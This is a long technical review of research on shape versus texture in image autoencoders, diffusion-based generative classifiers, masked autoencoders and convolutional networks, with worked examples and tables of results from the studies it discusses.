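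Recording only what kind of texture an image has also does not reduce squared error. Suppose some images have stripes, others have a checkerboard, and the phase is random in both. A bit that distinguishes stripes from checks, without giving the phase, does not reduce the error, because both patterns average to the same flat grey. Even if a code identified the elephant's skin perfectly, a decoder trained with squared error might still draw a plain grey surface.

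The assumed pixel variance $\sigma^2$ also affects what a VAE stores. Storing a fair coin toss exactly adds at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ to the KL term on average. In the first set of images, the side bit lowers the total squared error by $100 \times 0.09 = 9$ and a texture sign lowers it by 0.0025. With $\sigma = 0.1$, dividing by $2\sigma^2 = 0.02$ gives gains of 450 and 0.125, so only the side bit is worth storing. With $\sigma = 0.01$, the gain from each texture sign rises to 12.5, and the VAE should store them all if its code is large enough. An apparent preference for outlines could therefore result from the choice of $\sigma$.

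In natural images, power tends to fall with the square of spatial frequency, so broad regions account for most of the total and fine patterns for only a small part, though people notice fine patterns easily. *Generative modelling in latent space* concludes that training on squared error alone tends to erase texture from the code altogether. On this account, the smeared fur reflects the choice of loss as much as how networks represent objects.

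### How other losses bring texture back

Most modern autoencoders for images add two further losses to prevent the blur. One is a perceptual loss, which runs the original and the reconstruction through a frozen, pretrained network and penalises differences between the activations. Smooth fur produces different activations from real fur, so this loss penalises it. A common choice is LPIPS, which takes its activations from classifiers like AlexNet or VGG. If those classifiers respond strongly to texture, the loss will penalise errors in texture heavily.

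An adversarial loss uses a second network, the discriminator, which trains alongside the autoencoder to distinguish reconstructions from originals. The autoencoder's loss falls when the discriminator mistakes a reconstruction for an original. This rewards realistic pictures, even if their details differ from the original's.

The example with 100 pixels shows how the decoder can then supply texture that is missing from the code. Suppose the code contains only the side bit. A decoder that draws flat halves has a squared error of 0.0025. If it adds its own random texture of plus or minus 0.05, half of the pixels will match the original exactly and the other half will be off by 0.1, for an average squared error of $0.5 \times 0.1^2 = 0.005$. The error has doubled, but the reconstruction has exactly the statistics of an original, so the discriminator cannot tell them apart. Someone who saw only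 the reconstruction would think that the code contained the texture.

Real autoencoders do something similar. *Generative modelling in latent space* describes comparing a photograph with its reconstruction by an adversarially trained autoencoder. The two often look identical side by side, but switching back and forth between them in the same place reveals many differences, especially in textured areas such as grass. The code presumably records that there is grass, and the decoder draws new blades. The post also attributes much of a large increase in compression to the adversarial loss. VQ-VAE, an earlier autoencoder, had codes with 4 times fewer positions than the image in each direction. VQGAN added the adversarial loss and increased this factor to 16 while still producing sharp pictures.

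These losses don't guarantee a good shape either. In 2016, Alexey Dosovitskiy and Thomas Brox trained a VAE on ImageNet with a combination of pixel, perceptual and adversarial losses. The new images it generated were sharp and locally plausible but made no sense as a whole. Generated images are only loosely comparable to reconstructions, but these show that sharp texture can appear without coherent shape.

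### What studies of codes have found

The simplest test case has no texture. In *Processing Simple Geometric Attributes with Autoencoders*, Newson, Gousseau and colleagues (2019) generated 3,000 grey-level images of a centred disk, each 64 × 64 pixels, varying only the radius. They trained a convolutional autoencoder that encoded each image as a single number. It reproduced the disks well, and a code halfway between those of a small and a large disk produced a disk of intermediate size.

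The code appeared to follow the disk's area, not its radius. An encoder can compute area by adding up the brightness of the image, and a version of the encoder without non-linear steps also worked. So the code contains the disk's size but not its roundness, which comes from a decoder trained only on disks. If an encoder only added up brightness, it would give a square the same code as a disk of equal area, and the decoder would then draw a disk with a clean outline instead of the square.

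Newson and colleagues also found out how the decoder draws the edge. They removed its biases, the constants that each layer adds to its results. Without them, multiplying the code by a positive number multiplies the whole output by the same number, and the decoder's output for a disk of radius $r$ took the form

$$D(E(x_r))(t) = h(r)\,f(t)$$

Here $t$ is the position in the image, $f$ is a single fixed profile and $h(r)$ is a factor that depends on the radius. The network could make this blurred spot brighter or dimmer, but not wider. With biases, the decoder can shift the values in its intermediate layers and cut them off at a threshold, so that a larger code gives a wider disk.

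The autoencoder could not draw disks larger than the largest in its training set. *Taking Apart Autoencoders* (Newson, Almansa and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the study, reported that it also failed to draw disks of intermediate sizes left out of training, and tested several forms of regularisation as a remedy. If a decoder can't fill a gap in the sizes of disks, its failure to draw an unusual cat would be weak evidence about the code.

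For real images, reconstruction quality depends heavily on the layout of the code. Manakov, Rohm and Tresp (2019), in *Walking the Tightrope*, trained 108 convolutional autoencoders with squared error on pictures of Pokémon, celebrity faces and everyday photographs. Each code was a grid, and they varied its height and width separately from its number of channels (the values stored at each position). For a 96 × 96 pixel image, codes of 3 × 3 × 48, 6 × 6 × 12 and 12 × 12 × 3 all contain 432 numbers, 1/64 as many as the image. Reconstructions of new images improved greatly with the height and width of the grid but only slightly with the number of channels.

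This suggests that many outlines are correct simply because the code resembles a shrunken photograph. A 12 × 12 × 3 code has the same dimensions as a tiny colour photograph, and shrinking a photograph of a cat keeps the rough outline while averaging away the fur. *Generative modelling in latent space* makes a similar point about the codes of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. Displayed as colours, they look like noisy, low-resolution copies of the image in which people can still recognise the animals. A shrunken copy contains the global shape, but so does the original grid of pixels, so the presence of shape in a code does not show that the autoencoder recognises the cat.

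The codes that gave good reconstructions were also not the most useful for classification. When Manakov and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the codes, more channels seemed to help, while a larger grid had only a weak effect. The classifiers did almost equally well on new images and on the autoencoders' training images, even where the reconstructions of new images were much worse. The researchers suggest that the encoder and decoder may overfit to different degrees. If so, the decoder may produce a bad reconstruction from a good code.

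Even the smallest codes gave decent reconstructions of new faces, but codes of similar size often gave unrecognisable reconstructions of new everyday photographs. The faces all had eyes and a mouth in roughly the same places, so a decoder could have learned that arrangement and needed the code only for the differences between faces.

Gatopoulos and Tomczak designed a VAE to separate outlines from texture. It first models a simplified version $y$ of the image $x$, then rebuilds the full image from $y$ and a second code $z$. In one version, $y$ is a line drawing produced by a standard edge detector. The loss has a reconstruction term and a KL term for each stage, so the model is roughly two VAEs joined together. They report accurate reconstructions from 16% of the original data, which they attribute to $z$ encoding all of the image's texture.

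This shows that a code can hold outlines and surfaces separately. It doesn't show that a network would separate them by itself, because the researchers chose the edge detector. Their measurements also give little reason to think that edges are a natural first step. On the celebrity faces, the ordinary VAE needed 3.12 bits per colour value. Adding line drawings made it slightly worse at predicting pixels, at 3.24 bits, while starting from shrunken images improved it to 2.88, as one would expect from the example with 100 pixels. The version with shrunken images used three stages, so the comparison isn't entirely fair.

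### Reconstructions from classifiers and other frozen encoders

The argument would bear more directly on classifiers if the reconstructions came from a classifier's own activations. Aravindh Mahendran and Andrea Vedaldi did this in 2014. They started from noise and adjusted the pixels to minimise

$$\lVert \Phi(\hat{x}) - \Phi(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda R(\hat{x})$$

where $\Phi$ stands for the activations of one layer and $R$ is a penalty for images that don't look natural. Many images produce nearly the same activations, so the penalty has a strong influence on which one comes out. Theirs included a term for differences between neighbouring pixels, which favours flat patches separated by edges. Clean outlines and plain surfaces can thus come from the penalty as well as from the network.

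In 2015, Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a decoder to do the same job in a single pass. It recovered colours and rough contours from the upper layers of AlexNet and even from its final class probabilities. This is probably the best evidence for the argument, because AlexNet classifies cue-conflict images by texture more often than by shape, yet its activations evidently keep some of the outline. The masks that Islam and colleagues later decoded from ResNet-50 are consistent with this.

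But the decoder was trained with squared error, so its output is an average of the images that could have produced the activations, as Dosovitskiy and Brox noted. The missing surfaces are therefore weak evidence about whether AlexNet encodes texture. Hermann and colleagues tested that with probes, which don't have to reconstruct the image, and could identify the texture in most cue-conflict images from AlexNet's last convolutional layer. A decoder could still produce blurred surfaces from that layer, because knowing that an image contains fur doesn't determine where each hair is.

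The current version of this method is the representation autoencoder, which combines a frozen, pretrained encoder with a new decoder. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, built them to improve image generators, not to study shape. They used three vision transformers: DINOv2, which learns from images without labels, SigLIP2, which learns to match images with text, and MAE, which learns to fill in hidden patches. The decoder was also a transformer, and its loss combined the three kinds described above:

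$$L = \omega_L\,\text{LPIPS}(\hat{x}, x) + \text{L1}(\hat{x}, x) + \omega_G\,\lambda\,\text{GAN}(\hat{x}, x)$$

L1 is the absolute difference between pixels, GAN is the adversarial loss, and the weights $\omega_L$, $\omega_G$ and $\lambda$ balance the loss terms. The table compares the results with those for SD-VAE, the autoencoder from Stable Diffusion. A lower rFID means that the reconstructions, as a set, look more like the originals. Probe accuracy is the share of ImageNet photographs that a linear probe labels correctly from the code.

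| Encoder | rFID | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SD-VAE | 0.62 | 8.0% |
| MAE | 0.16 | 68.0% |
| SigLIP2 | 0.53 | 79.1% |
| DINOv2 | 0.49 | 84.5% |

The results contradict the general rule, assumed by many researchers, that encoders like DINOv2 keep the meaning of an image and lose its fine detail. A suitable decoder can produce sharp pictures from the same kind of code, so smeared surfaces are weak evidence of what such encoders have discarded. The encoder with the best reconstructions had the lowest probe accuracy of the three, so reconstruction quality is also a poor guide to how easily one can read off the object's label.

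A good reconstruction from a representation autoencoder doesn't mean that the encoder selected the most important features, because the autoencoder has no bottleneck in the usual sense. Its code for a 256 × 256 image consists of 256 lists of 768 numbers, or 196,608 in total, which is exactly as many as the image has colour values ($256 \times 256 \times 3$). The SD-VAE code has only 4,096 numbers.

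The rFID score doesn't distinguish recovered detail from invented detail either. It compares the average and spread of certain features across all the originals with those across all the reconstructions, so a decoder that returned the right photographs in the wrong order would get a perfect score. Some of the improvement also comes from the decoder alone. Zheng and colleagues lowered rFID from 0.58 to 0.49 by using a larger decoder with the same DINOv2 encoder.

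Researchers continue to build on the method. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) treats it as a test of the encoder, on the principle that a good representation should decode back into the original data. *PixelDiT2* (2026) describes a variant called RPiAE, which adapts the encoder while keeping it close to a frozen copy and then compresses its features. These changes may help with generation, but a picture decoded from an adapted encoder's features is weaker evidence about the original encoder.

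Of the studies found, *Teaching CNNs to mimic Human Visual Cognitive Process & regularise Texture-Shape bias* (2020) comes closest to directly comparing reconstruction with classification. It made four versions of each photograph of an object on a white background: a silhouette, a texture sample, a greyscale copy and an edge drawing. A separate encoder turned each version into a code. The system first learned to rebuild the original photograph from all four codes, then to name the object from them, weighting the codes separately for each task. The silhouette received 23.7% of the total weight for reconstruction and 21.0% for classification, while the texture sample received 22.3% and 22.8%.

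The argument predicts the shift away from shape, but the shift is small and the paper gives no error bars. The greyscale copy, which contains both shape and texture, received the most weight in both tasks. A weight also doesn't measure reliance, since later layers can amplify a code with a small weight. When the researchers forced the two sets of weights to agree, accuracy rose from 58.7% to 61.8%, and from 52.0% to 56.9% on images with conflicting shapes and textures. An ordinary network scored only 14.5% on those images, but it was not given separate silhouettes. The study therefore compares two ways of using cues that the researchers had already separated, and gives little evidence about which cues an ordinary classifier would pick out.

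### Separating the code from the decoder

A researcher can find out how much the decoder supplies by shuffling the codes among the training images and training a new decoder on the mismatched pairs. With squared error, the new decoder's best output is the average of all the images, so anything correct in its pictures comes from the data set, not the code. For centred faces, that average would still have eyes and a mouth in about the right places. In the first 100-pixel example, it would be a uniform grey with an error of 0.0925, compared with 0.0025 for a decoder given the correct side bits.

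Shuffling the codes only after training would make the decoder in the same example draw the wrong side bright half of the time, and the error would be $0.0025 + 0.5 \times 0.6^2 = 0.1825$. The pictures would look as clean as before. The disk decoder would likewise draw perfect disks of the wrong size. If the outlines in a reconstruction stay sharp with the wrong codes, their sharpness comes from the decoder, and only the match to the particular image is evidence about the code.

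Another control is to train several decoders on the same frozen encoder, with different losses, designs and training images. A decoder trained with squared error shows roughly what the code determines on average, and one that draws a different sample each time shows which details the code doesn't determine. If ten samples from the same code have the same outline but different hairs, the code probably determines the outline but not the hairs.

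Agreement among samples from a single decoder can be misleading. The personal blog post *playing with vision embeddings* describes pictures generated from codes of 384 numbers, with four attempts for each photograph. The attempts varied but shared faults such as too much contrast and misplaced or duplicated objects. The author blames much of this on the image generator. Decoders with different designs would be less likely to share such faults, though they could still all produce something that was common in all their training images.

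Cue-conflict images are useful because they break the usual link between shape and texture. A decoder trained on ordinary photographs can learn that cat outlines go with fur, and then draw fur from a code that contains only the outline. It could also learn to draw an elephant's outline from a code that contains only grey, wrinkled skin. If the input were the elephant-skinned cat of Geirhos and colleagues, fur in the reconstruction would suggest that the decoder had filled in the texture, and a trunk would suggest that it had filled in the shape. If the reconstruction showed a cat with elephant skin, both cues must have passed through the code, because nothing in ordinary photographs would have led the decoder to combine them.

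A decoder trained only on photographs may fail on such images because they are unfamiliar. Training it on images with randomly assigned textures, such as those in Stylized-ImageNet, would reduce this problem and prevent the decoder from learning which texture belongs to which shape. The encoder would have to stay frozen, because training it too would change the representation under study. The test images would have to be different from the training images, so that the decoder could not memorise the combinations.

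A researcher could make the missing comparison with a classifier's decisions by decoding the same cue-conflict images from a late layer of ResNet-50 and sorting the reconstructions by the network's classifications. If the cat's outline were just as clear for images classified as "elephant" as for those classified as "cat", seeing the outline would not help to predict the classification. The test would not settle how a generative model chooses a label, because that must be judged from the model's decisions rather than from how its pictures look.

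## Whether learning to generate images makes a network rely on shape

An image generator has to draw whole objects, so it may need to represent shape in a way that a classifier does not. In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) turned three text-to-image generators into classifiers and tested them on the cue-conflict images. All three classified the images by shape about as often as people do. But these generators differ from an ordinary ResNet-50 in many ways besides their training objective, and several of these can raise shape bias by themselves.

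### Classifying with an image generator

A generative classifier picks the label $y$ that is most probable given the image $x$. By Bayes' rule, this probability is proportional to $p(x|y)\,p(y)$. If every label is equally likely beforehand, the classifier picks the label under which the generator gives the image the highest probability.

Two of the generators, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, are diffusion models, which learn to remove random noise from images with the help of a caption. They don't output $p(x|y)$ directly, so Jaini and colleagues used the denoising error as a stand-in. They first picked a noise level $t$ between 0 and 1 and added that much noise to the test image. The model then estimated the clean image once for each label, with a caption such as "A bad photo of a cat". They compared each estimate with the original image, repeated the process with new noise, and chose the label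 with the lowest average error:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_{y}\; \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\Big[\,w_t\,\lVert x - \tilde{x}(x_t, y, t)\rVert^2\,\Big]$$

Here $x_t$ is the noisy image, $\tilde{x}$ is the model's estimate of the clean one, and the average is over the noise $\epsilon$ and its level $t$. The weight $w_t = e^{-7t}$ makes errors at low noise levels count most. For Stable Diffusion, $x$ is the autoencoder's encoding of the image.

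Suppose the image is the elephant-skinned cat and the labels are cat, elephant and bottle. With invented errors at three noise levels, the calculation looks like this:

| Noise level | Weight | Cat | Elephant | Bottle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 10 | 9 | 11 |
| 0.3 | 0.12 | 30 | 40 | 45 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 60 | 90 | 100 |
| Weighted sum | | 10.4 | 12.0 | 13.9 |

The classifier's output is "cat". At the lowest noise level the wrinkles are still visible, and the label "elephant" accounts for them slightly better. At higher levels the noise hides the wrinkles but not the outline, and the model fills in the wrong animal when given the label "elephant". If only the lowest noise level counted, the output would be "elephant", so the choice of noise levels can determine whether the classification matches the shape or the texture.

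The third generator, Parti, turns an image into a sequence of discrete tokens and predicts them one after another. It can therefore compute the probability of the whole sequence under each caption in a single pass, without adding noise.

People have an average shape bias of 96% on these images. The table gives the networks' shape bias and their average accuracy on 17 sets of altered images, such as silhouettes, sketches and blurred photographs.

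| Network | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 99% | 71% |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 69% |
| Parti | 92% | 58% |
| ViT-22B | 87% | 80% |
| CLIP, one caption per label | 80% | 55% |
| CLIP, 80 captions per label | 57% | 71% |
| ResNet-50 | 21% | 56% |
| ResNet-50, trained with noise | 57% | 57% |
| ResNet-50, trained and tested with noise | 78% | 43% |

ViT-22B is a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters, trained to predict labels for about four billion images. Its shape bias of 87% was the highest of any network before this study, so a network can come fairly close to human shape bias without learning to generate images.

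The method doesn't work for every generator. Muse, which fills in masked tokens, classified even undistorted photographs at about chance level. When it could not generate a convincing object for a label, its output stayed close to the original image, so a wrong label often had the lowest error. Jaini and colleagues suggest that another way of extracting classifications from Muse might work better.

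### Noise and low resolution

The noise used in diffusion hides fine texture before it hides large shapes. Suppose the noise changes each pixel's brightness by about 0.3 at random, while fur varies by only 0.05 from hair to hair. The noise then hides the fur's texture. But averaging over a block of 100 pixels reduces the noise to 0.03, so a difference of 0.3 between a dark cat and a light wall is still obvious. Using broad regions therefore helps a network that trains on such images, whatever its loss.

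Jaini and colleagues tested this by training a ResNet-50 to predict ImageNet labels from noisy photographs. Its shape bias on clean cue-conflict images was 57%, compared with 21% for an ordinary ResNet-50, and it rose to 78% when they also added noise to the test images. The 78% figure is nearly three-quarters of the way from the ordinary ResNet-50 to Imagen, with no generative objective. The network also trained for 300 passes through the data instead of the usual 90, because the task was harder. Only the rise from 21% to 57% reflects a change in the network. The rest came from hiding texture in the test images, and accuracy on those noisy images fell to 43%.

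Imagen also has the advantage that its base model works on images of 64 × 64 pixels, which lack most of the fine texture. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, removed fine texture from the test images they gave to OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. Shrinking the images to 64 × 64 pixels and enlarging them again raised its shape bias from 60% to 91%, and a Gaussian blur raised it to 96%. A ResNet-101 reached 80% with a slightly stronger blur. Neither network had any extra training.

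Wolff and colleagues conclude that low resolution is enough to explain why Imagen behaves like people. They also argue that blur is appropriate for a comparison with the human experiment, because people are less sensitive to fine patterns when they see an image for only 200 milliseconds. The blur width that best approximated this loss of sensitivity was about the same as the width that made OpenCLIP's mistakes most similar to people's.

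The blurred networks may not recognise shapes any better, though, because shape bias also rises when a network recognises fewer textures. *FlexiViT* (2022), a study of transformers that cut images into patches of different sizes, reports that this was the main reason larger patches gave a higher shape bias. If a network gave the shape label for 20% of the images with or without the blur, and the blur cut its texture answers from 30% to 5%, its shape bias would rise from 40% to 80%. OpenCLIP's average accuracy on the altered images fell only from 78% to 72% with the blur, but that average does not separate shape answers from texture answers.

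Low resolution also can't explain all three generators' results in the same way. Stable Diffusion received images of 512 × 512 pixels and Parti 256 × 256, though Stable Diffusion's compressed code and Parti's tokens may both lose some fine texture. But Parti reached 92% without diffusion noise and at a higher resolution than Imagen, so something else must have contributed, whether the generative objective, the captions, the amount of data or the tokens.

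Another result makes it doubtful that Imagen recognises objects mainly by their contours. Imagen was about as good as people on blurred images but much worse on high-pass images, which keep edges and fine detail but remove broad regions of light and dark. Jaini and colleagues suggest that the weights $w_t$ may be partly responsible. But the result also fits a model that relies on those broad regions, which would classify the elephant-skinned cat as a cat without following its outline closely.

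### Captions and scale

All three generators learned from captioned images, and so did CLIP, which matches images with text but does not generate images. CLIP's shape bias of 80% with one caption per label is the fairest comparison, because the generators also used one caption per label. With 80 differently worded captions per label, the same network's shape bias was 57%. The choice of captions alone changed the score by 23 points, more than the difference between Stable Diffusion and CLIP with one caption.

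Training on captions doesn't guarantee a high score either. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) found that CLIP models had a weaker texture bias than networks trained on labels, but the best CLIP transformer scored only 46.4%. The study suggests that size matters too, given ViT-22B's 87%. But size cannot be the main reason for the generators' scores, because all three were smaller than ViT-22B and trained on less data.

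Jaini and colleagues also tested two versions of CapPa, a model that learns to write captions for images. Both had a higher shape bias than most ordinary classifiers but a lower one than the three image generators. This fits the view that learning to generate images increases shape bias beyond the effect of captions, but CapPa and the generators also differ in design and data. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot attribute any difference between their models to a single factor.

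### Generators trained only on ImageNet

Testing generators trained only on ImageNet and its labels rules out captions and extra data as explanations for any reliance on shape. *Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification* (Sudakov, Babenko and Baranchuk, 2026) compares several such generators with DINOv2, which learns without labels. All the models were of similar size and trained on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels. The paper reports accuracy on sketches, which contain little natural texture, but does not measure shape bias.

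| Network | ImageNet photographs | Sketches |
|---|---|---|
| RandAR, generator of tokens in any order | 81.3% | 45.9% |
| DiT, diffusion model | 77.2% | 36.7% |
| VAR, generator of tokens from coarse to fine | 63.0% | 15.3% |
| DINOv2 with a linear probe | 82.7% | 35.4% |

RandAR was much better than DINOv2 on sketches, although slightly worse on photographs. It predicts discrete tokens and uses no diffusion noise, so a generator doesn't need that noise to do well on sketches. But VAR, also a generator, was by far the worst of the four, so learning to generate images isn't enough to do well on sketches.

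Accuracy also depended on how the label was extracted from the model. RandAR can predict an image's tokens in any order, and the probability it assigns to the image depends on the order. Sudakov and colleagues found that a smaller RandAR classified 28.9% of the sketches correctly using one random order, and 40.9% with the same weights when they averaged the log-probabilities over 20 orders. Maps of the tokens that favoured the correct label highlighted isolated parts of the object with a single order, and more of its form with 20.

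One argument for training a network to generate images is that it must then account for every part of the image, whereas a classifier can stop at the first cue that predicts the label. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) proposes this as the reason its generative classifiers performed better than ordinary ones when the test images differed from the training images.

But a model that accounts for the whole image must also account for the texture and the background. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) found that diffusion classifiers lost far more accuracy than OpenCLIP on a test of dependence on the background. This makes sense because these classifiers add up the error over the whole picture, so a patch of grass contributes as much as an equally large patch of cow. A high shape bias therefore doesn't mean that a generative classifier concentrates on the object.

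### Masked autoencoders

If rebuilding images were enough to produce a preference for shape, masked autoencoders should have it. A masked autoencoder (MAE) learns to fill in the hidden patches of an image, usually 75% of them, without captions or diffusion noise. *Understanding Masked Autoencoders via Hierarchical Latent Variable Models* (2023) measured how its shape bias depends on the share of hidden patches:

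| Hidden patches | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape bias | 13.5% | 25.5% | 24.6% | 25.6% | 20.1% |

All five versions strongly preferred texture, and the best relied on shape only slightly more than the ordinary ResNet-50. Hiding a moderate amount of the image may have worked best because a gap of that size is the hardest to fill from the neighbouring fur alone. When very little is hidden, the surrounding texture is enough, and when nearly everything is hidden, the outline may be impossible to guess.

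Studies disagree about whether MAEs rely on texture more than label-trained networks do. *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?* (2023) found that masked training made transformers depend more on texture than label training did. *Understanding Masked Image Modeling via Learning Occlusion Invariant Feature* (2022) found that the label-trained network had the lowest shape bias of those tested. The first study used linear probes on stylised ImageNet photographs, while the second used the shape-bias score.

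The length of training may also matter. The 2022 study found that masked networks moved towards texture as they trained for longer, and suggests that they learn to complete shapes within the first few passes through the data and learn surface detail afterwards. This fits an observation in *PixMIM* (2023) that MAEs use much of their capacity on fine detail. Training a network to predict a second network's activations for the hidden patches, instead of their pixels, avoids some of that detail. *A Unified View of Masked Image Modeling* (2022) reports that this tended to increase shape bias.

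An MAE is not straightforward to compare with Imagen, because it produces pixels and has no label to vary. Researchers have to add a classifier and train it with labels before they can measure shape bias. The MAE's preference for texture could therefore come partly from the added classifier.

### Slanted surfaces covered in dots

Polka dots on a slanted surface look narrower and closer together where the surface is further away, so texture can itself show shape. Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *On Human-like Biases in Convolutional Neural Networks for the Perception of Slant*, used this to study what autoencoders learn. They rendered 2,000 images of dotted surfaces folded down the middle, either towards the viewer (convex) or away (concave). They independently varied the slant of the surface and the camera's field of view, both of which change how the dots look. Four kinds of autoencoder learned,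 without labels, to rebuild each image from a code of 64 numbers.

The codes represented slant and field of view largely separately. In the main autoencoder, the direction in which the codes varied most had a correlation of 0.82 with slant and 0.08 with field of view. The next direction had a correlation with field of view of 0.55 for concave surfaces and −0.34 for convex ones. A linear classifier distinguished convex from concave surfaces with 84% to 98% accuracy, depending on the autoencoder. It made most of its mistakes when the field of view was small, as people do.

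Networks trained with labels gave mixed results. A ResNet trained only to tell convex from concave did so perfectly, but its code mixed up slant and field of view. A second network, which used the same encoder as the main autoencoder, kept them apart when trained on the same labels. Both networks represented slant well when the label was the slant itself. Reconstruction therefore produced well-separated codes more consistently, but label training could also do so with the right network design or a more informative label.

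These results are about encoding and don't show that an autoencoder decides by shape. The decisions were made by a linear classifier trained with labels. The images also didn't put shape and texture in conflict, because the dots were the only cue to the slant. Wang and colleagues consider it natural that the codes followed the things that varied in the images, since there were so few of them.

The quality of the reconstructions was again a poor guide to what the codes represented. The main autoencoder produced the sharpest pictures because extra connections carried fine detail around its code, but the code did not separate regular dot patterns from irregular ones. The same design without those connections lost fine detail in its pictures, but its code did separate the two kinds of pattern.

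The study followed an earlier one on gloss, in which a generative model predicted people's judgements better than a ResNet trained with labels. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) repeated the gloss comparison with the same architecture for both models. The purely label-trained network did better than the purely generative one, and a mixture of the two objectives did best. The generative model's original advantage apparently came from its architecture, and the same could be true of some of the differences in slant.

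### Changing only the loss

Chang Ortega and colleagues used the same method to test shape bias, in what is the closest experiment so far to isolating the generative objective. They used joint energy-based models, which are classifiers that also learn how probable an image is. An ordinary classifier gives each label a score $f_y(x)$, and only the differences between the scores affect the label probabilities. With two labels, scores of 2 and 1 give probabilities of 73% and 27%, and so do scores of 7 and 6. The overall level of the scores is therefore free to represent something else, and these models use it for the probability of the image:

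$$p(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_y e^{f_y(x)}$$

where $Z$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The image with scores of 7 and 6 is $e^5 \approx 148$ times as probable as the one with scores of 2 and 1.

The generative part of the training raises $p(x)$ for real images and lowers it for images the network has produced. The network produces these images by changing an input step by step to make it more probable. A number $\alpha$, from 0 (labels only) to 1 (generation only), sets the balance between generative training and ordinary training on labels. The researchers trained 11 networks on ImageNet with the same architecture and different values of $\alpha$.

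Shape bias rose steadily with $\alpha$, to nearly 70%. For networks with $\alpha$ of at least 0.3, it rose further when the researchers first adjusted the test image to make it more probable under the network. With $\alpha = 0$, the adjustment made almost no difference. These results are good evidence that a generative objective can increase shape bias without captions, more data or a different architecture.

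This test gives less support to the paper's broader conclusion that a balance of the two objectives is best. Shape bias kept rising as the generative share increased. The score at $\alpha = 1$ was unreliable because that network had never learned to match images to labels, so the experiment can't show how purely generative training affects shape bias.

The generative training may also have raised shape bias for a reason unrelated to drawing whole objects. Changing an input step by step and training the network on the result is similar to adversarial training, which earlier work had linked to a higher shape bias. The ImageNet networks received codes from Stable Diffusion's autoencoder instead of pixels. The codes were the same for every $\alpha$, so they can't explain the rise, but the effect might differ in size for networks given the full texture.

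An experiment on diffusion itself would have to keep the noise fixed as well. Two networks with the same layers could train on the same ImageNet photographs, at the same resolution and with the same random noise. One would learn to predict the label, and the other to recover the clean image when given the label. Only the loss would differ, apart from the small parts that input or output the label. If noise explains the generators' shape bias, the two networks should have about the same shape bias at each noise level in the test images. If the objective matters, the denoising network should have a higher shape bias at every noise level, including on clean images.

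The experiment would have to extract answers in two ways. First, each network would use its own method, which for the denoiser means choosing the label with the lowest error. Second, a linear classifier trained on ordinary photographs would use the activations from the same layer of each frozen network as input. If the denoiser preferred shape only with the lowest-error method, the preference would come from that method and not from what the network had learned to represent. The experiment should report shape and texture answers separately, and it should also test ordinary photographs with weakened texture, to measure reliance as well as preference.

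## Whether architecture or training produces the texture preference

Training on noisy photographs greatly raised ResNet-50's shape bias without changing its architecture, which suggests that its usual preference for texture comes from training. In *CNNs Don't See Shape* (2026), a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Ali Kayyam argues instead that texture bias is built into convolutional networks and that more data or altered training pictures won't remove it.

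### The argument from receptive fields and pooling

Kayyam's argument concerns the early filters and pooling. Filters in early layers cover only a few pixels, so they can respond to the spacing of hairs in fur but can't compare a cat's ears with its tail. Pooling then discards the exact position of each response. Fur has the same statistics all over the cat, so its texture hardly depends on exact positions, but an outline depends on them. Pooling should therefore remove more of the shape than of the texture.

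How much it removes is less clear. The last feature maps of ResNet-50 still have 7 × 7 positions, enough to distinguish an ear at the top of the picture from a tail at the side, and linear probes could usually identify the shape from these maps.

Kayyam tested the argument on images of 28 × 28 pixels. Each contained either a square filled with a grating (parallel stripes) or a circle filled with dots, at a random size and position, so shape or texture alone was enough to label every training image. Kayyam trained four types of network on 5,000 of these images for ten passes and averaged the results of ten runs. The networks were an ordinary convolutional network; a sparse convolutional network, in which only a few units are active at once; a small vision transformer; and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), in which every unit receives input from all the units in the layer before it.

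All four networks labelled new images of the same kind almost perfectly. Kayyam then swapped the textures, so that the squares had dots and the circles had stripes. Accuracy, measured by shape, collapsed because the networks labelled the images by texture. With two labels, guessing would score 50% and always choosing by texture would score 0%. The networks also did better with texture alone than with shape alone, so the tests of preference and reliance agreed. The texture stayed inside the object in the swapped images, which avoids the objection that texture covers more of the picture than shape does.

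But the MLP and the transformer followed texture too, so the result doesn't show that convolution is the cause. An MLP has neither small filters nor pooling. Kayyam included it as a network with no built-in spatial preference, so any reliance on texture would have to come from the data alone. By that reasoning, at least part of the texture preference in this experiment came from the images.

The images themselves could produce the texture preference. A circle that just fits inside a square covers π/4, or 79%, of the square's area, and the two shapes differ only at the corners. A square 14 pixels wide covers 196 pixels and the circle about 154, so they differ by roughly 10 pixels at each corner, while the textures differ throughout the interior. Almost any learner would find the stripes and dots before the corners, particularly when the corners are in a different place in each image.

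The comparison between texture alone and shape alone is also biased towards texture. A patch of texture always has an outline, so Kayyam removed shape by covering the whole image with texture. This gave the networks more texture than they had in training, while the shape-only images gave them no extra shape. However, Kayyam repeated the study with textured versions of MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothes), where the shapes differ by more than their corners, so the choice of a square and a circle cannot fully explain the texture preference.

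The sparse network is better evidence for an effect of architecture. It was trained on the same images with the same loss as the ordinary convolutional network, yet it was substantially more accurate on exchanged textures and on shape alone, but no better on the textured digits and clothes. *Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity* (2023) had already linked sparse activity to shape bias. Kayyam presents the sparse network as a proof of principle and does not claim that sparsity makes a network represent global shape.

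### Learning from labels that require shape

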